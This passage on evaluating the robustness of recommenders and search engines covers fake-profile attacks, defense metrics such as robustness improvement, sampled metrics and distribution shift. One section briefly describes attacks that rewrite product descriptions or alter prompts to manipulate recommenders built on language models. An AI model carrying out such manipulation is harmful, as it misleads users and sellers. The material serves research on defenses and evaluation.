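That shortcut fails for other targets. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds on a matrix factorization recommender, using five targets chosen at random from all items and five from items with fewer than five ratings. The table shows the target hit ratio for the top 50, with 3% fake users and an attacker who knows 40% of the data. TNA aims its fake profiles at the most influential users, and GCoAttack improves its profiles by training against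 a defended recommender.

| Dataset | Targets | Before | Average profiles | TNA | GCoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | Random | 20.7% | 12.1% | 68.3% | 85.8% |
| FilmTrust | Unpopular | 0% | 0.2% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| MovieLens-100K | Random | 5.4% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 50.1% |
| MovieLens-100K | Unpopular | 0% | 21.0% | 41.5% | 98.7% |
| MovieLens-1M | Random | 0% | 27.3% | 29.1% | 30.0% |
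| MovieLens-1M | Unpopular | 0% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 99.8% |

On FilmTrust, average profiles made the random targets less visible, although the attack was meant to promote them. A study that reported only the 12.1% would make the attack look modestly successful.

Five targets are also very few. The starting value of 20.7% is about what we would see if one target film were on every list and the other four were on none, so another random draw of targets could start from 0%, as the draw on MovieLens-1M did. Using more targets and reporting a separate result for each level of popularity would make the scores less dependent on chance.

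Unpopular targets were much easier to promote on MovieLens-1M but slightly harder on FilmTrust. A result for unpopular items is therefore not a reliable worst case or an estimate for the average item.

The choice of K also affects these results. Wang and colleagues set K to 50, partly because differences between defenses are easier to see in longer lists, and partly because many real systems use this kind of recommender to pick candidates for a later ranking step. For such a system, the 99.8% means that the target nearly always reaches the ranking step, though users may still never see it.

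An average target hit ratio, like an average prediction shift, can hide a strong effect on a small group of users. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) reports that attacks often reach only a subset of vulnerable users.

### How little accuracy a successful attack costs

The users' loss is usually the relative drop in overall hit ratio or NDCG, calculated on test items unrelated to the target. Even a completely successful attack may hardly change this measure. Suppose each user has one test item, which is equally likely to appear at any of the 20 ranks when it makes the list. An attacker then puts an unwanted product at the same rank on every user's list, and everything below it moves down one place.

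| Target's rank on every list | Target HR@20 | Loss in overall HR@20 | Loss in overall NDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 5% | 3.2% |

The hit ratio falls by 5% in every case because only test items at rank 20 drop off the list. The loss in NDCG equals the weight of the rank that the target takes. An operator who accepts a 5% loss in overall accuracy could therefore approve a system that shows the attacker's product to every user.

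### Scoring a defense

Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, introduced robustness improvement (RI), which measures how much of an attack's effect a defense removes. Wang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, give the formula as

$$RI = 1 - \frac{HR_{\text{defended}} - HR_{\text{clean}}}{HR_{\text{undefended}} - HR_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here all three values are target hit ratios. RI is 1 if the defense returns the ratio to its clean level and 0 if the defense has no effect. If the ratio is 0 on clean data, 0.40 under attack and 0.10 under attack with the defense, RI is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75, which means the defense removed three-quarters of the attack's effect.

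The survey by Zhang and colleagues prints a different denominator, the undefended value minus the defended one. The same example then gives 1 − 0.10/0.30 = 0.67. The difference grows as the defense gets worse:

| Target hit ratio with the defense | RI | RI as printed in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | −2 |
| 0.40 (no effect) | 0 | undefined |

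The printed version is almost certainly a mistake, because a measure of defenses has to give a meaningful value even when a defense has no effect. Anyone comparing RI values from different papers should recalculate them from the hit ratios.

Errors in those hit ratios also have a large effect on RI. For TNA on random FilmTrust items, one of Wang and colleagues' tables gives an undefended target hit ratio of 68.3%, while another gives 12.5%, apparently because the values for three attacks were shifted by one column. The ratio with their defense is 51.3%, so RI is 0.36 with the first value and 4.75 with the second.

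RI can slightly exceed 1, without any error, when the defense makes the target less visible than it was on clean data. This may be unfair to an honest seller whose product a competitor promoted. A defense could also get a high RI by hiding every obscure item. To check for this, an evaluator can run the defended recommender on clean data and compare how often unpopular items appear with and without the defense.

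A high RI against old attacks may not last once attackers know about the defense. Wang and colleagues' defense, TCD, trains three models together, each learning from ratings on which the other two agree. They report that it removed over 82% of the attacks' effect on unpopular targets on average. GCoAttack is trained against TCD, and on MovieLens-1M it still put unpopular targets on 86.4% of lists, down from 99.8% without the defense, which is an RI of only 0.13. On MovieLens-100K, however, TCD cut GCoAttack's target hit ratio from 98.7% to 0.7%, so knowing the defense did not always help the attacker.

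### One attack and 10% misclicks on news data

Zhang and colleagues compared many defenses on MIND, a dataset of news clicks. They ran a bandwagon attack and, in a separate test, added 10% random misclicks. They used two recommenders, matrix factorization and SASRec, which predicts a user's next click from the order of earlier ones. The table shows results for SASRec under the attack, with overall NDCG@20 in percent.

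| SASRec with | Clean NDCG@20 | Attacked NDCG@20 | Reported "loss" | Target NDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 6.50 | 6.34 | 2.46% | 0.083 |
| GraphRfi | 6.35 | 6.29 | 0.94% | 0.067 |
| LLM4Dec | 6.39 | 6.31 | 1.25% | 0.060 |
| LoRec | 6.52 | 6.72 | 3.07% | 0.003 |
| APR | 6.14 | 6.09 | 0.81% | 0.088 |
| ADVTrain | 6.33 | 6.36 | 0.47% | 0.104 |

GraphRfi, LLM4Dec and LoRec aim to detect fake users, while APR and ADVTrain perturb the model or its data during training to make the model more robust. With LoRec, accuracy rose from 6.52 to 6.72. The survey uses the absolute value of the change, so this gain appears as a 3.07% loss, which looks worse than the 2.46% without a defense.

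The smaller a defense's reported loss, the more visible the target was. ADVTrain has the smallest loss, so someone choosing by loss alone would pick it, but the target was more visible with it than with no defense. LoRec has the largest loss and almost removed the target from the lists.

Correcting the sign would put LoRec first, but overall accuracy still wouldn't be a good measure of this attack. ADVTrain would come second because its accuracy also rose slightly, and the changes in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs. The target scores varied by only 0.001 or 0.002 between runs, so most of the differences between them are clear.

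The survey doesn't give the unit of target NDCG. If it is a percentage, like the overall scores, few users saw the target even without a defense, so a defense had little to prevent. If it is a fraction, at least 8% of users saw a target. The defenses rank the same either way, but an operator deciding whether to install one would need to know the unit. The survey team also developed LoRec (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *LoRec*). Developers usually know how to get the best out of their own method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

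The misclicks reduced accuracy far more than the attack did. SASRec allows the fairer comparison because its clean NDCG@20 was 6.50% in both tests, and it lost 16% of that score to misclicks and 2.5% to the attack. Matrix factorization lost 22% to misclicks and 3% to the attack, but these figures are harder to compare because Zhang and colleagues limited the model's training in the attack test. Its clean score was 0.69% there and 4.57% in the misclick test.

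This doesn't mean that misclicks are six times as dangerous, because overall accuracy measures what the model learns about all users and items, and random misclicks affect all of it. Fake profiles are meant to move a few items without changing the other recommendations. A careful attacker would want only a small loss in accuracy, because that makes the attack harder to notice.

### Clicks that are already noisy

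Overall accuracy is a suitable measure for misclicks because they have no target, but the "clean" data already contain real misclicks. PLD, a training method that favors clicks likely to be genuine, raised matrix factorization's score from 4.57% to 5.24% with no misclicks added. With 10% misclicks added, the model with PLD scored 4.76%, still above the ordinary model's 4.57% without them. Most likely, PLD also reduced the effect of noise already in the data. The test therefore measures only the harm from added misclicks.

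The test clicks also include accidental ones, and ignoring these does not raise a recommender's score. Asking a sample of users whether they meant to click would give cleaner labels. Misclicks added at random may also be easier to filter out than real ones. People can accidentally click only on what a site shows them, so real misclicks are probably concentrated on prominent items, where they look more like genuine interest. An evaluator could add misclicks in proportion to how often each item was on screen and compare the results with those from random misclicks.

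### Scoring against a sample of items

Calculating a score for every item and every user can be slow with a large catalog. Many studies therefore rank the test item against a small random sample, often 100 items the user hasn't interacted with. Krichene and Rendle (2022), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, show that this can reverse the order of recommenders. With $n$ items in the catalog, $m$ in the sample and a true rank of $r$, the expected rank in the sample is

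$$1 + m\,\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

An item at rank 100 out of 10,000 has an expected rank of about 2 when ranked against 99 sampled items. It then looks like an excellent recommendation, though hardly any user would scroll down to rank 100.

In an experiment on MovieLens data with samples of 100, the recommender with the lowest exact recall@10, NDCG@10 and average precision had the highest sampled score on all three. Repeating the test doesn't reveal this error, because the sampled scores barely vary between repetitions and so have small error bars.

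Krichene and Rendle also tested corrections. The simplest reverses the formula to estimate an item's rank in the whole catalog from its rank in the sample, then calculates the metric from the estimated rank. Applying their formulas to a target item, again with a catalog of 10,000 items and a sample of 99, shows how sampling could affect an attack study's results.

| Target's true rank, before and after | Exact HR@10 | Sampled HR@10 | Sampled and corrected |
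|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 300 | 0% to 0% | 47% to 99.9% | 0% to 5% |
| From 50 to 5 | 0% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 61% to 96% |

In the first case, no user sees the target, but the sampled score more than doubles. In the second, the attack succeeds completely, but the sampled score doesn't change. The correction helps a lot, but it still can't reliably distinguish rank 50 from rank 5, because a target at either rank often comes first in the sample.

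Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling wherever possible. *LLM4MEA* (2025), a study of attackers who copy a recommender by querying it, still scored each test item against 100 sampled ones. When a paper uses 100 sampled negative items, small differences between its hit ratios are unreliable, and even their order may be wrong.

### Datasets and baselines that change the result

The same attack can have very different effects on different datasets. In Wang and colleagues' tests, average profiles put unpopular targets on almost no lists on FilmTrust but on 95% of lists on MovieLens-1M. The attack size was 3% on both datasets, which meant about 24 fake users on FilmTrust and 181 on MovieLens-1M, while the targets had fewer than five real ratings on each. A study should therefore report the number of fake users as well as the percentage.

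Researchers rarely test on the same data. Zhang and colleagues counted more than 50 datasets in the papers they surveyed, and nearly half appeared in only one paper. Some researchers also test on a subset of a large dataset, which others can't reproduce without the list of selected users. Zhang and colleagues criticize this practice, but they also sampled users from MIND and left out those with fewer than five clicks. Publishing the selected users and the split into training and test data would let others test on the same data.

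Poorly trained baselines can mislead in a less obvious way. Zhang and colleagues limited the training of matrix factorization in the attack test because, with more training, the target scores were too low under every defense to compare them. This choice followed the settings of an earlier study and made the differences visible, but the low scores with more training suggest that better training alone may stop most of this attack. The model in that test also had less than a sixth of the accuracy it had in the misclick test, so no operator would choose to run it. A stronger attack on a well-trained model would be more informative.

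One defense, adversarial training, adds noise during training. More noise gives more protection but lowers accuracy, so Wang and colleagues capped the noise at one value as a compromise. A fairer comparison would test each defense at several settings and plot the target hit ratio against overall accuracy, so that readers could compare defenses at equal accuracy.

### Recommenders built on language models

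Some newer recommenders generate recommendations by prompting a language model with a user's history and the item descriptions. A seller can try to influence these systems by rewriting a product's title or description, without creating fake users. The edit takes effect once the new text is in the prompt, so the evaluator can compare the lists before and after it without retraining the model, as with a search engine.

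The main metrics are still the familiar ones. Yang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a high target hit ratio. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge their attack by how much it increases the exposure of unpopular targets. They contrast it with attacks like CheatAgent, which alters the prompt to make all recommendations worse and so needs a measure of overall accuracy. Privacy studies need different measures. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) measures how well an attacker can tell whose data are in the prompt, and *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) measures how closely an attacker can reconstruct the prompt's text.

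Zhao and colleagues' attacker knows neither the model nor its prompt, but can send a limited number of queries, rewrite the target's text and create a few fake accounts, so the budget has more parts than before. A complete report would state a limit for each part and give the target hit ratio for the new text alone, the fake accounts alone and both together, since a filter for fake accounts doesn't stop an attack that rewrites a title.

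As with edited search documents, a target item may deserve its higher score, for example if a seller replaces "Lamp 4471" with "Dimmable reading lamp". Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier attacks for distorting what an item is or adding misleading descriptions. To distinguish deserved gains from misleading ones, assessors can check whether the new text is true of the product, and the evaluator can measure how much an accurate rewrite of the same length raises the target hit ratio.

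GuardAgent, Yang and colleagues' defense, is a language model that looks for manipulated descriptions and revises its written rules after mistakes. It learns by picking the manipulated text from pairs that contain one. In a real catalog, nearly all descriptions are ordinary, so false alarms matter much more. If one description in 1,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 95% of the manipulated descriptions but also flags 1% of the ordinary ones, only about 9% of its alarms are correct. An evaluator should test a detector on a realistic mix of descriptions, then measure the target hit ratio again after removing what it flags.

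## Measuring performance under distribution shift

Search engines and recommenders can also get worse without an attacker, because searches, collections and users' tastes change. According to Liu and colleagues, about 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new. An evaluator can test at least seven kinds of shift. Each needs its own comparison, because a score can fall for reasons unrelated to the shift.

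| Shift | What differs from the training data | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New subject area | Documents and queries | A model trained on that subject, on the same test set |
| New query types | What users ask for | A model trained on that query type, on the same test set |
| Misspelt or reworded queries | Only the wording | The same queries in their original wording |
| Growing collection | Which documents exist | The same queries before and after the additions |
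| Later time period | Documents, queries and sometimes the right answers | An up-to-date model on the same period |
| Changed user tastes | What people like | An up-to-date model on the same users |
| Different exposure | Which items users had a chance to click | Clicks on items shown at random |

### The drop rate and harder test sets

Wu and colleagues measure the effect of a shift with the drop rate. With $M_{old}$ for the score on familiar data and $M_{new}$ for the score on new data:

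$$DR = \frac{M_{new} - M_{old}}{M_{old}}$$

Suppose a neural ranker scores 0.45 on web pages and 0.36 on legal documents, a drop rate of −20%. If BM25, the reference, falls from 0.30 to 0.24 on the same two test sets, its drop rate is also −20%, so the neural ranker has lost no more in relative terms. Training on web pages cannot explain BM25's drop, because BM25 is not trained on them, so the legal test set may simply be harder.

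An evaluator can build this comparison into the score. With $B$ for the reference system's scores:

$$DR_{adjusted} = \frac{M_{new}/M_{old}}{B_{new}/B_{old}} - 1$$

The adjusted drop rate in the example is 0, but the neural ranker's absolute lead over BM25 has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.12.

*L2R* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the adjustment can matter. Its collection started with 2.8 million documents, mostly about technology and writing, and nearly doubled over three sessions that added documents about lifestyle, recreation and science. The table compares BM25 with a neural retriever that was never updated. Scores are percentages, and each session has its own test queries.

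| Metric and system | Initial collection | After the third session | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit ratio@5, neural | 41.0 | 41.6 | +1% |
| Hit ratio@5, BM25 | 40.0 | 44.5 | +11% |
| Recall@100, neural | 48.4 | 35.4 | −27% |
| Recall@100, BM25 | 47.1 | 37.6 | −20% |

The neural retriever's hit ratio rose slightly, but its recall fell by more than a quarter. Much of this discrepancy comes from the test set, where the average number of relevant documents per query rose from 4.2 to 8.3. That makes it easier to get one of them into the top 5 but harder to find them all. After adjusting for BM25, the drop rate is −9% by hit ratio and −8% by recall, so both metrics show that the neural retriever declined relative to BM25.

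### When BM25 is a poor reference

The adjustment assumes that a harder test set hurts both systems equally. Wu and colleagues' results provide a check. They sorted MS MARCO queries by answer type, such as location, number or person, and took 15,000 training queries and 300 test queries of each type. The table shows MRR@100 on queries with numerical answers.

| Training queries | BM25 | LambdaMART | BERT | ColBERT |
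|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.270 | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0.325 |
| Location | 0.253 | 0.238 | 0.190 | 0.227 |
| The four other types | 0.265 | 0.267 | 0.247 | 0.285 |

Every score in this table comes from the same 300 queries, so differences between rows can't come from a harder test set. We can therefore also split the 47% loss mentioned earlier, when ColBERT went from location questions (0.432) to numerical ones (0.227). About half of the drop (0.107) reflects harder questions, because ColBERT reaches only 0.325 on numerical questions even with the right training. The other half (0.098) reflects the missing training.

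BM25 would have given a lower estimate of how much harder numerical questions are than location questions. When tuned for each type, it scores 0.312 on location questions and 0.270 on numerical ones, a drop of 13%, while ColBERT's score drops 25% even with the right training for each type. Adjusting for BM25 would therefore attribute some of the effect of harder questions to missing training. A fixed test set avoids this problem but requires training data from the new area. Operators often lack that data, and BM25 is then still the practical choice.

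Training on four other query types instead of one cut ColBERT's performance loss from 30% to 12%. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that more varied training helps. However, if each type contributed all of its training queries, the model saw four times as much data, and the extra data could also explain the improvement. ColBERT did better on location questions after training on questions about people (0.456) than after training on location questions (0.432), but with only 300 test queries, that difference could easily be due to chance.

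Wu and colleagues also trained rankers on one collection and tested them on another. The next table covers MS MARCO's web pages, scored by MRR@100, and Robust04's news articles, scored by MAP. QL is another word-matching method. "Own" means the training data came from the same collection as the test queries.

| Ranker | Web test: own | Web test: news training | Drop rate | News test: own | News test: web training | Drop rate |
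|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QL | 0.250 | 0.243 | −3% | 0.255 | 0.249 | −2% |
| BM25 | 0.278 | 0.217 | −22% | 0.252 | 0.197 | −22% |
| LambdaMART | 0.271 | 0.230 | −15% | 0.240 | 0.217 | −9% |
| BERT | 0.280 | 0.167 | −40% | 0.239 | 0.209 | −12% |
| ColBERT | 0.336 | 0.123 | −64% | 0.214 | 0.208 | −3% |

BM25 lost 22% in both directions, although it has only two settings to tune, one for repeated words and one for document length. The average document has 471 words in the news collection and 1,129 in MS MARCO, so settings that suit one may not suit the other. A study that uses BM25 as a reference should publish the settings, because a badly tuned BM25 can make a neural model look robust.

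ColBERT's drop rate of −3% on news doesn't show robustness either. Robust04 has only 250 queries, of which about 160 were left for training. The ColBERT trained on them scored below BM25, so a version without that training could nearly match its score even if it wasn't robust. The ranker DRMM shows the same problem more clearly. It scored 0.200 on web pages after training on news but only 0.133 after training on web pages, a "drop rate" of +50%.

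### Misspelt and reworded queries

Queries that differ only in wording are easier to compare, because the same relevance labels apply to both versions. The evaluator shouldn't adjust this comparison for BM25's performance, because only the typos make the test harder. Measured against BM25, BERT's 28% loss from one typo per query would shrink to 6%.

Wu and colleagues added random typos but left the first and last letter of each word unchanged, because psycholinguistic studies have found that people can still read such words. Losses can grow quickly with the number of typos. RankSVM, for example, lost 21% with one and 46% with two. People's typing errors aren't random, so pairs of misspelled and corrected queries from user logs would be more realistic.

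Wu and colleagues also added, removed or replaced whole words, which can change a query's meaning. If "side effects of aspirin" becomes "side effects of guitar", the old labels no longer apply, and it is not an error for a ranker to stop returning pages about aspirin. Even careful rewording can change the meaning, since "cheap hotels in Rome" and "hotels in Rome" have different best answers. Assessors should check a sample of original and altered queries and exclude pairs that differ in meaning.

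Evaluators can collect natural variation in queries by describing a need to many people and asking what they would type. UQV100, a dataset from 2016, contains such queries for 100 needs. All queries for the same need can share a set of labels, so evaluators can compare how a system performs on different people's wordings.

Newer models still depend on wording, as ReasonIR's loss in the synonym test showed. GTE-Qwen2's gain in the same test may mean that some of the new queries were clearer than the originals. An evaluator can check this by including BM25 and asking assessors which version of each query is clearer.

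### Averages over many collections

A test on one new collection may say more about that collection than about the model. Evaluators therefore often test a retriever on many collections that it has not trained on, which makes the test "zero-shot", and average the scores. With $M_c$ for the score on collection $c$ and $C$ for the number of collections:

$$\text{Zero-shot average} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} M_c$$

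The best-known benchmark of this kind is BEIR, which Thakur and colleagues released in 2021. It has 18 collections, on subjects that include biomedicine, finance and news, and its main metric is NDCG@10. At the time, several dense retrievers that outperformed BM25 on MS MARCO did worse than BM25 on average across BEIR, but current dense retrievers score well above BM25 on it.

An average can hide which collections produced it, as in this invented example:

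| Collection | BM25 | Neural retriever |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The neural retriever has a higher average score than BM25 but scores lower on three of the four collections. If it was trained on queries from collection A, its result on A isn't zero-shot. Without A, the neural retriever averages 0.35, while BM25 still averages 0.40. Evaluators should publish the score for every collection and count the collections on which the model beats the reference.

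Training on benchmark data has become common. Some BEIR collections, such as HotpotQA and FEVER, come with large training sets, which developers use because they improve retrievers. MTEB, a broader benchmark that includes BEIR collections, now shows what share of its tasks each model was not trained on. This figure depends on developers disclosing their training data. It also doesn't fully cover a language model's pretraining data, which may include the test documents or even published answers.

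Fresh test data offer better protection against contamination. The 2024 benchmark AIR-Bench uses language models to write new queries for existing documents, but a generated query may copy words from its source document, which helps BM25 and makes the test less like real search. Human-written queries for documents published after a model's training ended are the safest choice. If the model's lead over BM25 is much smaller on such a collection than on a similar public one, contamination is a likely explanation, though differences between the collections could also shrink the lead.

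### Unjudged documents on new collections

When the relevance labels in a new collection come from the results of older systems, a new retriever may return relevant documents that no assessor has seen. The usual scoring counts these documents as irrelevant.

Suppose BM25's top 10 contains six relevant and four irrelevant documents, all judged. A neural retriever's top 10 has five relevant, two irrelevant and three unjudged documents. Standard scoring gives BM25 a precision@10 of 0.6 and the neural retriever 0.5, but the neural retriever's true score could be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. If it scored 0.7 on a fully judged older collection, its drop rate is between −29% and +14%. Adjusting for BM25 does not change this uncertainty, because BM25 has no unjudged results.

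Thakur and colleagues found that when annotators judged previously unjudged results in a BEIR collection about COVID-19, the scores of some dense retrievers rose much more than BM25's. Studies on new collections should therefore report what share of each system's top 10 lacks judgments. If the shares differ widely, assessors need to judge those documents before anyone can compare drop rates.

Missing relevance labels can distort scores more as a collection grows. One of Cai and colleagues' two test collections has only one labeled relevant document per query, although many other documents are relevant too. Each addition can bring more of these unlabeled documents, which push the labeled one down the ranking and lower MRR even if users see equally good results.

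### Forgetting and forward transfer

Developers often update a neural retriever by training it further on new documents, which can make it worse at old queries. To measure this, an evaluator tests the model on every session's queries after each training update, or session. In the invented example below, $p_{i,j}$ is the model's score on the queries of session $j$ after session $i$.

| | Session 1 queries | Session 2 queries | Session 3 queries |
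|---|---|---|---|
| After learning session 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After learning session 2 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| After learning session 3 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced two scores for such tables in work on image classification. Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier session with the score right after the model learned it. Forward transfer is the score on each session just before the model learns it, minus the score $b_j$ of an untrained model. With $T$ sessions:

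$$BWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}(p_{T,j} - p_{j,j}) \qquad\qquad FWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}(p_{j-1,j} - b_j)$$

Backward transfer in the example is (−0.06 − 0.04)/2 = −0.05. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) replaced it with a forgetting score that starts from the best earlier result:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i<T}\, p_{i,j} - p_{T,j}\right)$$

For session 1, the best earlier score is 0.54, so forgetting is 0.10. The average over sessions 1 and 2 is 0.07. Unlike backward transfer, this version counts the loss of improvements that came after the first training. However, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so forgetting can appear to grow with the number of sessions even if the model's true performance stays the same.

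Cai and colleagues use this forgetting formula for search, but they measure forward transfer by averaging the scores on all later sessions, without subtracting the original formula's baseline. Liu and colleagues' survey repeats their formula, and *Advancing continual lifelong learning in neural information retrieval* (2023) also leaves out the baseline. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) had already used this version, which it credits to Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues. It reports a forward transfer of about 0.1 on images of ten digits. Guessing would score the same, so the original formula would give about 0.

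Two papers use the name for something else again. In *PromptDSI* (2024) and *MixLoRA-DSI* (2025), forward transfer measures how well a model learns a new set of documents, so it uses scores from after the training. For the example, the three versions give:

| Meaning of "forward transfer" | Value |
|---|---|
| Next session's score before learning it, minus an untrained model's score (assumed to be 0) | 0.28 |
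| Average score on all later sessions | 0.25 |
| Average score on each session right after learning it | 0.48 |

An untrained retriever, the original baseline, scores almost 0 on a collection of millions of documents, so subtracting its score has little effect in search. BM25 is a more informative baseline. If BM25 scores 0.31 on session 2 and 0.29 on session 3, a forward transfer of −0.02 means that the neural model is slightly worse than BM25 on documents it has not yet learned.

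Small errors in these formulas can reverse a result. *PromptDSI* gives a formula for forgetting of the initial collection as the final score minus the original score, with negative values set to 0. Under this formula, a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 would count as no forgetting. The two terms are presumably in the wrong order.

Measured forgetting also depends on which documents the model searches. Cai and colleagues test old queries on the collection from the same session, so any drop in score comes from the model. Users search the current collection, where new documents are ranked against old ones and may answer old queries better. *Replication and Exploration of Generative Retrieval over Dynamic Corpora* (2025) reports separate results for queries about the original documents and queries about the added ones. An evaluator can also run the old queries on both the old and the current collection,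 with updated labels for the current one.

Updating a retriever doesn't always help. Cai and colleagues found that in their last session, the retriever without updates had a recall@100 of 35.4%, while one retrained from scratch on all the data had 33.9%. They suggest that the retraining treated unlabeled relevant documents as irrelevant examples. Their own method reached 38.2%, just above BM25's 37.6%. A retrained model is therefore a useful comparison but not an upper limit on performance.

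### Search over time

Many tests of growing collections only simulate the passage of time. *MixLoRA-DSI*, for example, divides existing datasets into an initial 90% of the documents and four additions of 2.5% each. If such a division is random, the new documents resemble the old ones, and the test measures the effect of adding documents rather than the effect of distribution shift.

LongEval, a series of evaluation campaigns that began in 2023, tests systems on data from different dates. Its web search task uses queries and pages from Qwant, a French search engine, and participants run the same system on earlier and later snapshots. The campaign compares the scores across snapshots by computing the relative drop in NDCG, which is the same as the drop rate.

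The labels come from a model of users' clicks, so they can change between snapshots because people want different pages, the pages have changed, or Qwant showed different results. Comparing only queries that occur in both snapshots removes the effect of changes in the choice of queries. But popular and lasting queries are more likely to occur twice, so results for them provide little evidence about performance on breaking news queries. An evaluator should report repeated and new queries separately, with BM25 scores for both.

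### Five robustness tests for recommenders

*RGRecSys* (Ovaisi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a toolkit that tests recommenders on five dimensions of robustness. It demonstrates the toolkit on MovieLens-100K with ten recommenders, including DSSM, whose design came from web search.

| Dimension | Change in the demonstration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Separate scores for women and men | Much worse for women across models |
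| Distribution shift | Share of men among test users cut from 74% to 50% | Every model got worse, ItemKNN and DSSM least in their groups |
| Transformation | Each test user's age changed by up to 10% | DSSM was the most vulnerable |
| Attack | 10% of training ratings replaced by random values | Every model tested got worse, logistic regression least |
| Sparsity | 25% of each user's training data removed | NeuMF and DCN were the most vulnerable |

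DSSM was robust to a new mix of users but not to small errors in their ages, a difference that operators need to know about and that a single robustness score would hide. The attack in the table has no target and is closer to random misclicks than to a fake-profile attack. Ovaisi and colleagues warn that one dataset and a few trials don't support strong conclusions about the models.

The first two dimensions overlap more than they appear to in the table. For a metric that averages over users, such as NDCG, changing the mix of men and women changes only the weights of the two groups. If men score 0.30 and women 0.20, the average is 0.274 with 74% men and 0.250 with 50%. For this change in mix, the loss always equals 0.24 times the gap between the groups, apart from sampling error. An evaluator who has both group scores can calculate the average for any mix without another test. A change in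 what women or men like would be a different kind of shift, which resampling can't produce.

### Time-ordered splits and leakage

To test for changing tastes, the evaluator has to divide the data by date. The *RGRecSys* demonstration, like many recommender studies, divides ratings at random. The model can then learn from ratings made in December and predict one from the previous March, which is leakage because no real recommender has data from the future.

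Holding out each user's most recent item can still leak future data into training. Suppose Anna's last rating is from March and Ben's is from December. Anna's March rating is in the test set, but all of Ben's earlier ratings, including those from April onward, are in the training set. The model can learn from Ben which films became popular in the summer, and can even recommend Anna a film that didn't exist in March.

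A single cutoff date for all users keeps later data out of training. Everything before the date goes into training and everything after it into the test, and the evaluator makes design choices, such as the model's settings, using only the earlier data. Some test users and items will then have no history. A recommender that learns only from ratings can't handle them, so they need a separate score. Repeating the test with several cutoff dates makes the result depend less on one unusual month, such as December, when people buy presents.

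Even with a clean split, a model's score can fall in a later month either because the model is out of date or because that month is harder to predict. Suppose a model trained on data up to June has an NDCG@10 of 0.080 in July and 0.060 in December, while another, trained on data up to November, scores 0.072 in December. The newer model avoids 0.012 of the 0.020 drop, and the remaining 0.008 suggests that December is harder to predict. Repeating the December comparison with only films already available in June would help separate changed tastes from new releases.

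### Items that users never had a chance to click

Even when the log is split by date, a test on it favors models that resemble the old recommender, because that recommender chose most of what users saw and could click.

Some datasets include items that were shown to people at random. For the Yahoo! R3 music data, 5,400 users each rated ten randomly chosen songs. For KuaiRand, a short-video app inserted random videos into users' feeds. An evaluator can train a model on the ordinary data and test it on the responses to random items. If model A does better on the ordinary data and model B does better on the random items, A's advantage may come from reproducing the choices of the recommender in use when the ordinary data was collected.

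Tests on randomly chosen items are small because showing people random items annoys them. These tests also contain few items that anyone loves, so they mostly measure whether a model can tell mediocre items from bad ones. Ranking ten random songs has the same weakness as scoring against any small sample of items.

If the site recorded how likely it was to show each item, the evaluator can use ordinary clicks and weight each one by 1 divided by that probability. A hundred clicks on a film with a 50% chance of being shown count as 200, and five clicks on one with a 1% chance count as 500. This corrects the bias on average, but the 500 is based on only five clicks, so one click more or less would change it by 100. The method can't correct the bias for an item that had no chance of being shown, because that item has no clicks to weight.

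## Weak queries, worst cases and certified guarantees

Most robustness scores are averages over queries or users, and an average can stay the same while some people get almost nothing useful. The table shows the average precision of three invented search systems on the same four queries. The last column compares each system with system A and counts losses double.

| System | Average precision on four queries | MAP | VNAP | Geometric MAP | Worst quarter | Risk-sensitive score |
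|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

MAP can't distinguish A from B, although B nearly fails on half of its queries.

### Measures of uneven performance

The variance of normalised average precision (VNAP) comes from Wu and colleagues' comparison of eleven rankers. It divides each query's average precision (AP) by the system's MAP and takes the variance of the results. For a set of queries $Q$:

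$$VNAP = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\frac{AP_q}{MAP} - 1\right)^2$$

System B's normalised scores are 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Each is 0.8 away from 1, so its VNAP is 0.64. System C has a perfect VNAP of 0 because it is equally bad on every query, so low variance alone is not a reason to use a system.

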